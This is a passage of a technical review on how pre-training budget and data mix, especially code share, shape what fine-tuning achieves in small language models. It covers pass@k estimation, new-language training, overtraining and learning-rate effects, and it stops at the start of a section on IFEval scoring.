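The share of code in pre-training data varies widely. Maveli and colleagues put it at 4.5% of 1.4 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA, about 17% of 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 87% of 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. A budget of 4.7 billion tokens, like that of TinyBrainBot-303M, would include about 0.2 billion tokens of code at the lowest share and 4.1 billion at the highest, an almost twentyfold difference from the data mixture alone.

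### What repeated attempts reveal

The usual measure for code is pass@k. The formula given earlier for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, requires the true success rate p, which nobody knows. Using the observed rate instead gives estimates that are too low on average. Researchers therefore sample n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, count the c programs that pass, and calculate

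pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct program. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

If 2 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 18/20, or 10%. Of the 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 programs, 43,758 include neither correct program, so pass@10 is about 76%. The simpler formula with p = 0.1 gives 65%.

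Pass@1 is an average over all the problems in a benchmark, so two models with the same score can differ in how reliably they solve each problem. One model might solve every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but the first has a pass@10 of 65% and the second still has 10%. A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@10 suggests that the model can write many of the programs but does so unreliably, and post-training might make it more reliable.

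A score of zero is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or something may be breaking every sample, such as a harness that removes the indentation Python needs. Drawing more samples won't help tell these two cases apart.

Post-training can raise a score just by making correct answers more frequent. To find out whether fine-tuning taught the model something, a developer should therefore compare pass@k at a large k before and after. Success on problems that the base model failed hundreds of times would suggest new ability.

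TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, has relevant results for very small models, though in mathematics and with only 16 attempts per problem. It trained a model with 90 million parameters on general text and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. This model solved 3 of 30 problems from one year of AIME, a difficult school competition, and 2 of 30 from the next. A model of the same size trained on worked solutions from the start solved 6 and 9. The counts are small and the second model saw far more worked solutions, but the results suggest that including the right text in pre-training can help a model solve more problems than using the same kind of text in a short fine-tuning stage.

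### Three correct programs out of 164

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2 1.7B, on the same four datasets in *Fixing It in Post*. Three of the datasets had between 0.8 million and just over 1 million examples. Coding tasks made up about 15% of the Tulu dataset and 13% of SmolTalk. The table shows both models' pass@1 on HumanEval and SmolLM2's accuracy on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

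| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | SmolLM2 1.7B, HumanEval | SmolLM2 1.7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.76% | 0.61% | 29.64% |
| Orca | 51.37% | 0.61% | 29.34% |
| Tulu | 58.54% | 1.83% | 49.43% |
| SmolTalk | 54.51% | 1.83% | 52.46% |
| TuluTalk | 56.49% | 1.83% | 54.13% |

SmolLM2's scores of 0.61% and 1.83% correspond to one and three solved problems out of 164. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the model "fails to generalize meaningfully" to code and probably falls back on templates such as empty functions and default print statements. They attribute this to the smaller model's limited capacity, because the same datasets clearly improved the larger one.

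Other measurements make that conclusion doubtful. *SmolLM2* (2025), the developers' own report, calls the base model's results in mathematics and code competitive and ranks it above Llama 3.2 1B on HumanEval. If SmolLM2 had solved only one problem, it could have beaten only a model that solved none. The developers ran their tests with lighteval, whereas Djuhera and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), by a third group, measured a score of 4.4% for the post-trained SmolLM2 1.7B on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems are generally much harder than HumanEval's. It is also odd that two of these datasets raised mathematics scores by more than 20 points and supplied over a hundred thousand coding examples each, yet added only two solved problems in code.

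The identical scores are weaker evidence of a faulty harness than the low scores are. Every dataset would produce 1.83% if every version of the model could solve the same three problems and no others. Identical numbers can also come from a copying error. In the same table, Djuhera and colleagues print the same ten values for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as for MuSR, a test of reasoning over stories, but their appendix gives different GPQA scores.

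The harness gave plausible results for Llama, so it can't be broken altogether. A mismatch with SmolLM2 seems more likely, perhaps in how the harness handles indentation or decides where a program ends. This could also explain the empty functions, because a complete function looks empty if the harness cuts it off after the first line. A developer could check this in minutes by converting the 164 reference solutions into SmolLM2's tokens and back, then passing them through the harness as if the model had written them. If they failed, the harness would be at fault. Otherwise, the next step would be to read the model's raw outputs and run the same checkpoint in lighteval.

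TII had a similar problem with a coding model of 90 million parameters. Early versions showed no ability to fill gaps in programs on a benchmark. The developers first attributed this to the model's small size, but then inspected the prompts and found that the text before each gap ended without the next line's indentation. The model had to supply that indentation, which its training examples hadn't prepared it to do. The developers changed the training data so that the model had to predict the indentation in half of the gap-filling examples. The finished model filled 22.66% of the gaps correctly on the first attempt and 40.75% within ten attempts.

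### Teaching a model a new programming language

Adding code to the training data is the most direct way to test whether too little code is the cause. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, did this with Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that existing models had been trained on almost no programs in them. They translated HumanEval and two other benchmarks, including a set of 227 hard problems, into both languages. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a post-trained coding model from Alibaba, solved 70.57% of the hard problems in Python but fewer than 1% in either new language.

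Most of the failed programs in Gleam and MoonBit weren't valid code. Syntax errors made up about two thirds of the failures for GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, and up to 90% for another model. In most established languages, they made up less than 10%.

The researchers then compared two ways of teaching the languages. In one, they fine-tuned the post-trained model on pairs of descriptions and functions. In the other, they continued pre-training its base version on whole code files and documentation. The last column of the table gives the results after they also added post-training to the second model, by a method explained below.

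| Test | Post-trained model, unchanged | Post-trained model, fine-tuned | Base model, further pre-trained | Further pre-trained, with post-training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleam, HumanEval | 6.49% | 24.74% | 32.99% | 56.23% |
| Gleam, hard problems | 0.40% | 3.04% | 12.47% | 26.08% |
| MoonBit, HumanEval | 11.04% | 34.74% | 41.62% | 50.71% |
| MoonBit, hard problems | 0.88% | 10.93% | 25.86% | 32.60% |

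Further pre-training beat fine-tuning in every comparison, but it also used much more data, with 28.3 million tokens against 3.6 million for Gleam and 13.7 million against 0.5 million for MoonBit. Fine-tuning had less data because it could use only functions that came with a description, and Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the result to this difference. The two methods also started from different models, one already post-trained and the other not. The experiment therefore shows that next-token training on raw code files is a practical way to teach a model a language with few worked examples, but it doesn't test whether this works better than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens.

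The last column is more useful for separating the two causes. The researchers subtracted the parameters of the original base model from those of its post-trained version and added the difference to the base model that had learned the new language:

θ_new = θ_language + (θ_post-trained − θ_base)

On the hard Gleam problems, the original base model solved none and the original post-trained model solved 0.4%. After further pre-training on Gleam, the scores were 12.5% without the added post-training and 26.1% with it. Post-training therefore added 0.4 points before the Gleam pre-training and 13.6 points after it. This is a large interaction as defined earlier, although the factor that changed was the amount of Gleam in the data rather than the total pre-training budget. The added parameters came from a model with very little ability in Gleam, so they can't have supplied much knowledge of the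 language and probably helped the new model use what it had just learned.

However, 28 million tokens were enough only because the model could already program. It mainly lacked the syntax, and after either kind of training, syntax errors caused fewer than 20% of the failures. A model with 300 million parameters that has never learned a programming language would also have to learn loops, variables and algorithms.

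The effect of the added post-training also depended on model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it reduced syntax errors in MoonBit by 73.5%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, these errors more than tripled, from 545 to 1,863, even though the model solved more problems overall on two of the three benchmarks. Giagnorio and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lost some of its command of the syntax in becoming better at following instructions. If so, post-training could weaken a still smaller model's syntax even more, though nobody has tested one this way.

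### When the code is there but the form is wrong

In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to fill gaps in programs written in Pharo, an older language with only about 2,000 public repositories. They used 387,159 Pharo methods. In continued pre-training, the gaps were always complete units of syntax, such as an expression in parentheses. In later fine-tuning, most gaps began at a random point and ran to the end of the statement, as they do when a programmer pauses in the middle of a line.

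The table shows pass@1 on a Pharo translation of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, for two of the models.

| Model and type of gap | Base model | After continued pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, complete unit | 32.5% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, random start | 18.1% | 13.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, complete unit | 71.1% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
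| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, random start | 45.2% | 27.7% | 52.8% |

After continued pre-training, four of the five models were better at filling in complete units of code but worse at filling gaps that started at a random point. Someone who tested only the random-start gaps would have concluded that more Pharo code had damaged the models' knowledge of Pharo. Fine-tuning reversed the loss. It seems to have used the same collection of methods with the gaps in different places, so the improvement must have come largely from practice with the form of the task.

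Kier and colleagues also saw base models fail to stop. When they asked the models to complete real changes from public projects, most outputs continued past the gap with extra code or leftover formatting tokens. This lowered the scores, because the researchers compared the whole output with what the programmer had written. When they removed the surplus text, the fine-tuned models still scored better, so poor stopping was only part of the reason for the base models' lower scores.

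### Very small models with and without code

Models need surprisingly few parameters to write short Python functions. TII trained Falcon-H1-Tiny-Coder, the 90-million-parameter model with the indentation problem, on 315 billion tokens. About 80% of this was code with gaps to fill, and the rest was educational web text and mathematics. The model solved 16.46% of HumanEval, or 27 problems, and 41.26% of MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, more than five times as large, scored 27.44% and 54.76%.

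These scores are evidence that a 1.7-billion-parameter model is large enough to solve more than three HumanEval problems. They also weaken the claim that the 286-million-parameter nanochat model couldn't be expected to understand code "at this scale without SFT". TII's coder is less than a third of the nanochat model's size and learned to program in a single training run on text that was mostly code. But it also had about 55 times the token budget, so the comparison can't separate the effects of more tokens and more code.

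The Turkish model ufakzeka-1, by contrast, still cannot write code after SFT, although Teke gives no benchmark score for this. Its 13.5 billion pre-training tokens came from Turkish web pages, documents, encyclopaedia articles and synthetic text, plus a small share of English mathematics. None of the named sources is a collection of code. The fine-tuning conversations were mostly stories, dialogues, questions about facts and arithmetic.

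| | Falcon-H1-Tiny-Coder | ufakzeka-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 90 million | 151 million |
| Pre-training tokens | 315 billion | 13.5 billion |
| Code in pre-training | About 80% | No code collection named |
| Separate chat fine-tuning | None described | 154,506 conversations |
| Code ability | 16.46% on HumanEval | None, according to its developer |

Neither missing post-training nor size alone can explain ufakzeka-1's failure, since it had post-training and was larger than the model that had seen code. Lack of code is the obvious explanation, although training on far fewer tokens and using a vocabulary built from Turkish text may also have contributed. In Teke's other results, the model got full marks on percentages and subtraction with borrowing once the fine-tuning data covered them, so one could add simple Python exercises and see whether it learns any of them. The test problems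 would have to be unlike those in the training data, because the model might otherwise solve them by memorising a few patterns.

### Does code in pre-training make JSON the default?

Code data may also affect tasks other than programming. To use a tool, such as a command line or a database, a model usually has to write a request in JSON, a format that puts named values between braces. A request for the free disk space on a computer might be `{"name": "bash_exec", "args": {"cmd": "df -h"}}`. A misplaced brace can make the request useless even if the rest is correct.

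Santillana argues that a model trained mostly on code will tend to produce such output by default. Source code is full of brackets, quoted names and nested values, so next-token training makes these sequences likely even if the model doesn't reason any better. The main evidence comes from the two Spanish security models described earlier. The smaller, code-heavy model wrote valid tool calls, while the larger, prose-heavy one didn't.

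Saved checkpoints show how the two models diverged. After 1,000 training steps, the code-heavy model gave the marker that opens a tool call an average probability of 86% on prompts that needed a call, and from step 30,000 onwards more than 99.9%. At the earliest surviving checkpoint of the prose-heavy model, the probability was 43%, and the model wrote valid calls for three of five examples. Over the next 12,000 steps, it trained on about 3.1 billion tokens, 90% prose and 5% code, and the probability fell below one in a million. The three valid calls were exact copies of training examples, so the prose seems to have erased a memorised habit rather than a general skill.

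Code alone can't have created the habit, because the marker is a special token that appears only in the tool-use examples. The code-heavy model's instruction data ran out early, so the model probably saw these examples close together near the start. A more cautious reading is that the examples taught the format and the code-heavy text that followed preserved it. Testing this would require giving two copies of one model the same tool-use examples, then continuing to train one on code and the other on prose.

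The code-heavy model had learned the format of a tool call but not when to make one. On prompts that mentioned a shell command or a known software vulnerability but didn't need a tool, it answered without one only 9% of the time.

The format does not have to come from pre-training either. When TII taught tool use to 90-million-parameter models, the scores were almost the same whether it mixed the examples into pre-training or added them in SFT. Raising the share of tool-use examples in SFT from 20% to 85% increased the score on a standard tool-use benchmark from 32.1% to 41.2%. Santillana repaired the prose-heavy model in 2,202 steps, which took about 3.3 hours on one rented graphics card. If a model never produces valid JSON, a short round of fine-tuning on varied examples is therefore worth trying before a new pre-training run with more code.

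## How the pre-training budget limits what post-training can achieve

Santillana's repair took only a few hours, but it started from a model with about a billion parameters that had trained on billions of tokens. Several groups have tested how the amount of pre-training affects what fine-tuning can do. They mostly fine-tuned checkpoints from one long run, and sometimes trained a separate model for each budget. Fine-tuning achieves very little at the smallest budgets and usually more as the budget grows, but at very large budgets the fine-tuned model can get worse.

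### Eight checkpoints of one model

Sun and Dredze used eight checkpoints of OLMo 1B, an open model trained on about 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on 6,000 examples of a single task, such as summarising news articles or recognising paraphrases. They gave another copy of each general instruction tuning, then tested it on multiple-choice benchmarks such as HellaSwag. They fine-tuned every checkpoint for the same number of passes over the data.

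The base model's scores improved early in pre-training and then levelled off on some tasks, and did not change during pre-training on others. The table shows the average gain from fine-tuning for each group of tasks at six of the checkpoints, in points out of 100. The token counts are approximate.

| Pre-training step | Tokens so far | Gain on tasks the base model never learned | Gain on tasks it learned in pre-training |
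|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 18,000 | 75 billion | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| 342,000 | 1.4 trillion | 28.6 | 0.4 |
| 505,000 | 2.1 trillion | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| 738,000 | 3 trillion | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Final model | 3 trillion | 29.0 | −0.5 |

On the tasks that the base model never learned, fine-tuning added 6 points after 4 billion tokens of pre-training and 30 points after 2 trillion, an interaction of about 24 points. Sun and Dredze's averages show that later checkpoints gain more, although they write the opposite in one place. The last two rows come from almost the same moment in training and still differ by 2.6 points, so the small ups and downs after 1.4 trillion tokens may be noise.

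One of these tasks was MNLI, in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The final base model scored 0% when it had to write out its answer, because it never produced one of the three labels. When Sun and Dredze instead took the label to which the model gave the highest probability, it scored 32.7%, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored 79.2%. The base model's MNLI score hardly changed during pre-training, yet later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after the same fine-tuning, so the extra text had evidently made the task easier to learn.

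On HellaSwag, by contrast, fine-tuning didn't help at any checkpoint, even the early ones where the model did badly. Only more pre-training raised the score. A developer whose small model does badly on such a test therefore has little reason to expect much from instruction tuning. But the contrast between the two groups is less clear than it looks, because the MNLI models were fine-tuned on MNLI itself, while the models tested on HellaSwag were fine-tuned only on general instructions.

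After fine-tuning, early checkpoints did well only if the test prompt looked like the training examples, whereas later ones did about as well with an instruction in ordinary English. Sun and Dredze infer that fine-tuning teaches the format of a task, while the ability to follow instructions develops with further pre-training. If so, a low-budget model should remain sensitive to wording after SFT, as TinyBrainBot's Instruct version is.

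### When to pay for more fine-tuning data

An earlier way to describe this trade-off was a formula for the loss. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B, another open model, on different amounts of data from five sources. They included recent mathematics papers, company emails, a cat's genome and an encyclopaedia of an invented universe. The 750 runs fitted the form

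L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the number of fine-tuning examples and L is the loss on new text from the same source. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. As p grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but G, the transfer gap, remains, so G limits how much general pre-training can help.

For the invented encyclopaedia, Barnett's estimates are A = 285, α = 0.73, G = 2.57, β = 0.123 and E = 0.54. With 100 fine-tuning examples as the starting point, they imply these reductions in loss:

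| Pre-training so far | From ten times as much pre-training | From ten times as many fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 14,300 steps (30 billion tokens) | 0.12 | 0.40 |

At the low pre-training budget, more pre-training and more fine-tuning data both help, and pre-training helps more. At the higher budget, fine-tuning data helps more, because general web text contains nothing about an invented universe and further pre-training therefore adds little.

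In Barnett's study, the benefit of extra fine-tuning data falls from 0.62 to 0.40 as pre-training grows, whereas the benefit of fine-tuning rose in Sun and Dredze's experiment. The two results are compatible. Barnett varied the amount of fine-tuning data and measured loss, which falls slightly whenever the predictions improve. A benchmark score rises only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones, so a weak model can improve considerably without scoring higher. None of Barnett's five sources tests instruction following, and the study covers only one model size.

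### A separate model for each budget

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters. They did not use intermediate checkpoints, so each run had a complete learning-rate schedule. The general pre-training budget for the 1-billion-parameter model ranged from 20 to 320 billion tokens. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, followed by SFT on 100,000 worked problems. Some models also went through reinforcement learning.

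With 20 billion general tokens, the fine-tuned model solved about 8% of the mathematics problems, using the most common of 16 answers for each problem. With the same post-training, it solved about 15% after 80 billion general tokens and only about 17% after 320 billion. Even the model with the smallest budget had trained on 70 billion tokens before SFT, including the extra mathematics text.

The comparison between the two sizes is more surprising. This table gives accuracy on the same problems with a single answer per problem.

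| Parameters | General tokens | Tokens per parameter | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 80 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 160 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 320 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 40 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

At 80 billion tokens, the larger model meets the 20-to-1 rule exactly and still does slightly worse than the smaller one. At 160 billion, it is far ahead. A developer who had stopped at 80 billion might have concluded that size doesn't matter for this kind of post-training. But the jump from 11.3% to 22.0% is abrupt, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds would show how much of it was luck. Qi and colleagues didn't test the models on these problems before SFT, so we can see how post-trained models improve with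 the budget but not how much SFT added to each score.

The kind of text mattered at least as much as the amount. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 160 billion general tokens, Qi and colleagues varied the mathematics stage and used the same 100,000 worked problems for SFT. The model solved 6.0% of a set of school problems without the mathematics stage, and 21.0% when that stage had 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text. The same SFT dataset could therefore look poor or good depending on the model's earlier training. Without the mathematics text, reinforcement learning sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone had.

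Qi and colleagues also tested whether a checkpoint can substitute for a finished model by comparing the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a 160-billion-token run with a model whose full run was 40 billion tokens. As base models, the two differed by only 0.3 points on general benchmarks. After the same SFT, the finished model solved 18.0% of the easiest competition problems within 16 attempts, compared with 9.4% for the checkpoint. This is probably partly because the checkpoint's learning rate had not yet come down.

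Sun and Dredze's first rows probably have this problem. Their 4-billion-token checkpoint comes from the first thousand steps of a 738,000-step run, and a model designed for 4 billion tokens would very likely have gained more than 6 points from fine-tuning. The direction of their result is credible, since separately trained models also improve with the budget, but the interaction is probably smaller than reported.

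### Budgets too small for instruction tuning

All these budgets are far above the point where instruction tuning fails altogether. Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, came close to that point with models of 14 million parameters. They collected 100 million tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, and had GPT-4 rewrite them in simpler language, which shortened the collection to 71 million. They did the same with a set of instructions and answers, so they could combine either version of the pre-training text with either version of the instructions.

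GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 1,594 simple questions, with up to 5 points each for grammar, coherence and relevance to the question.

| Pre-training text | Instruction data | Grammar (of 5) | Total (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Simplified | Original | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Original | Simplified | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Simplified | Simplified | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Simplified pre-training text helped in both comparisons, even though there was less of it. But no model came close to giving usable answers, and part of the best score came from stock replies such as "As an AI, I do not have the capability". Scores were also lower for questions unlike any in the instruction data, which suggests that the models were partly reproducing familiar answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that a corpus of this size is not enough for a model of this size to learn to follow instructions.

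All four models had gone through instruction tuning, so a lack of post-training can't explain their bad answers. Their grammar scores suggest too little pre-training. A model that can't write a correct sentence has not learned enough from general text, and examples of good answers are a slow way to teach it. A developer who looks only at the bad answers might blame the instruction data and collect more of it.

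We can't tell from the experiment whether the models had too few tokens or too few parameters, because neither varied. Small size alone is unlikely to explain the bad grammar. Yang and colleagues cite earlier models with 1 to 33 million parameters that wrote coherent children's stories after training on a narrow corpus of 472 million tokens. A tiny model can apparently learn to write sentences if it has enough simple training text, though following varied requests may take more.

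At this scale, post-training can also make up a large share of total training. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes a model with about 100 million parameters that processed 728 million words in pre-training and another 180 million in instruction tuning, a fifth of the total. For the models that OpenAI described in 2022, the share was under 2%. When the share is as large as a fifth, a gain after instruction tuning may come just from training on more text, so it is weak evidence of whether the base model already had the ability.

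Instruction tuning starts to work somewhere above 100 million tokens of pre-training. TinyBrainBot, with 303 million parameters and 4.7 billion tokens, follows simple instructions after SFT, and ufakzeka-1, with 151 million parameters and 13.5 billion tokens, holds conversations. These models differ from Yang's in size as well as token count, so they give only a rough range for the threshold. A hobbyist could locate it more precisely by training a model with 150 million parameters on 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 billion tokens and giving each version the same SFT. By the 6ND estimate, the four pre-training runs would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two days on one graphics card running at 40 trillion useful operations per second.

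### When more pre-training makes the fine-tuned model worse

When the pre-training budget is already large, more tokens can hurt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 1B, the model Sun and Dredze used, on an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

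The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, but its fine-tuned version did not. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with 3 trillion tokens than with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on general benchmarks such as ARC, which put it level with a model pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss is only 2% or 3%. They didn't find it in 7-billion-parameter models with budgets of up to 3 trillion tokens. Qi and colleagues report a similar decline outside mathematics for their 1-billion-parameter model beyond 160 billion tokens, but the evidence is mixed. After SFT, majority-vote accuracy fell from 25.6% to 24.8%, while single-answer accuracy rose from 23.8% to 25.3%.

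Longer pre-training may also make the result depend more on the choice of SFT dataset. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on two datasets, the Anthropic conversations and Alpaca Farm. A language model then judged which of the two resulting models gave the better answer. The model trained on the Anthropic data won 14% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 9% at a later one.

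The researchers connect this to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes from a text. They measured how many independent directions these lists use:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i. Four directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variation and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. It rose with longer pre-training over the same checkpoints, and Li and colleagues suggest that the richer representations let the model pick up more of the peculiarities of its SFT data. They describe their findings as mainly correlational. The change in win rate is also open to a simpler reading, that the Anthropic data became a worse choice for later checkpoints, and two datasets are too few to rule it out.

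### Why longer training could make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues suspected that the same change to a model's parameters does more damage after longer pre-training. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. Noise of a fixed size raised the loss on ordinary web text more in models trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

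Suppose a larger pre-training budget lowers the base model's loss on general text from 3.40 to 3.35, but fine-tuning then adds 0.15 to that loss instead of 0.05. The fine-tuned model's loss rises from 3.45 to 3.50, even though the base model improved. These numbers are invented, but in the real loss curves, the fine-tuned model's loss also rose with a larger budget, after falling at first, once the loss added by fine-tuning grew faster than the base model's loss fell.

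A developer can choose a lower learning rate for a more fragile model, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test on a 30-million-parameter model with the learning rate that worked best for each of six fine-tuning tasks. With enough pre-training, loss on general text still rose for four of the tasks, including mathematics and Python code. Loss on the fine-tuning task rose for only two. More pre-training is therefore more likely to harm a model's other abilities than the one that fine-tuning targets.

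They also offer a simplified mathematical model, a network that learns one feature of its data at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature improves the base model but gives later noise one more thing to damage. For a feature of strength σ, in a network with d dimensions and noise of variance γ², the loss after noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one makes the disturbed model worse. Larger disturbances make this happen earlier. The model is linear and much simpler than a language model, so although it shows that overtraining is possible in principle, it can't be used to predict the budget at which overtraining starts.

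### More tokens or a lower learning rate?

The falling learning rate could also help explain the OLMo results, because later checkpoints of a run were trained on more tokens but also at a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this fall is an important part of the cause.

Their argument uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the damage is approximately

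increase in loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature in its direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, and doubling the change quadruples it. In the simplest form of training, a learning rate of η is stable only where the curvature stays below about 2/η, because larger steps overshoot. A tenth of the learning rate therefore permits ten times the curvature, so a model can settle in a narrower valley of the loss, where small changes cost more. Language models train in a more complicated way, and Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that they obey the same limit.

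Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase. When the learning rate began to fall, both this sensitivity and the loss of general ability after fine-tuning rose sharply. If the number of tokens were the only cause, both should have grown throughout. The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate plays a part, though the researchers say they "technically cannot claim causality".

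The learning rate at the end of training can't be the whole explanation. In Springer's experiments with small models, each budget had its own run that ended with a learning rate of zero, yet longer runs still produced more fragile models. Those runs lowered the learning rate gradually over their whole length, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, which may reconcile the results.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include Springer and two of the original co-authors, supports this idea. It varied the length of the final phase of pre-training, when the learning rate falls, in models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens. The base model had the lowest loss when this phase took up 20% of training, but the shortest phase tested, 5%, gave the best balance between learning a new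 task and keeping old abilities. The recipe that gives the best base model can therefore be the wrong choice if fine-tuning comes next.

Watts and colleagues also tried a training method that looks for flatter regions directly. At each step it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient there to update the original parameters. The base models were no better than usual and sometimes slightly worse. But after fine-tuning on code to the same level, loss on general text rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the advantage grew with the token budget. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so they also tried using it for only the last 50 billion tokens of training, on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion. This reduced the decline in general ability after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%.

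The benefit was smallest for Tülu 3, the only general instruction dataset in the small-model experiments, probably because it is closer to the pre-training text than code or music notation is. Ordinary instruction tuning may therefore damage even a fragile model less than training on a specialised task does.

Falling learning rates can also help fine-tuning. In Qi's comparison, the finished model learned mathematics from SFT much better than the unfinished checkpoint did. Rofin and colleagues say that models in sharper regions learn new features and forget old ones faster, which would account for both results. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can make OLMo's fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable, so that a small disturbance during training changes the resulting model more.

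### Which small models are at risk

OLMo 1B began to perform worse after fine-tuning once its pre-training exceeded 2,000 tokens per parameter, over 100 times the 20-to-1 rule. TinyBrainBot-303M was pre-trained on about 15.5 tokens per parameter and the nanochat model on about 20, so overtraining is not a plausible reason for their weaknesses. The experiments at low ratios all suggest that more pre-training would make these models' post-training more effective.

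The commercial model LFM2.5-350M was pre-trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter, far more than any model in these experiments, and its developer still considered further post-training worthwhile. Either the damage from that much pre-training is small compared with the gains, or the training recipe limits it. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the earlier checkpoints.

Anyone who fine-tunes such a model can at least keep the learning rate low. Rofin and colleagues found that in four models with about a billion parameters each, a lower rate preserved more of the model's general ability at the same loss on the SFT data. As with factual recall, testing the model before and after fine-tuning would show how much of that ability it lost.

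## Why instruction-following benchmarks mislead about a model without alignment training

Testing a model before and after fine-tuning is only useful if the test measures the same thing both times. Developers often test instruction following with IFEval, the benchmark of automatically checked rules on which pre-training made such a difference to Olmo 3. A post-trained model's score shows how well it keeps to the rules, but a base model's score also depends on luck and on whether the model responds to the prompt at all.

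### How IFEval works

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted a test that needs neither human raters nor a language model as judge. They chose 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, output in JSON or no commas. They added one to three randomly chosen instructions to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove contradictory prompts and reword the rest, and then edited the prompts by hand. The benchmark has 541 prompts.

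The program gives each instruction a pass or a fail. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. A response that follows two of three instructions counts as two passes out of three for instruction-level accuracy but as a fail for prompt-level accuracy.

Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions with the asterisks that mark bold text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. This makes eight versions, including the original, and the response passes if any of them does. Loose scoring can therefore pass a response that broke the rules, such as one that exceeds a word limit only because of its first line.

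| Measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Prompt level, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Instruction level, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Instruction level, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

A single "IFEval score" on a model card could be any of four metrics, which differ by up to 16 points for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model.

### What a base model does with a prompt

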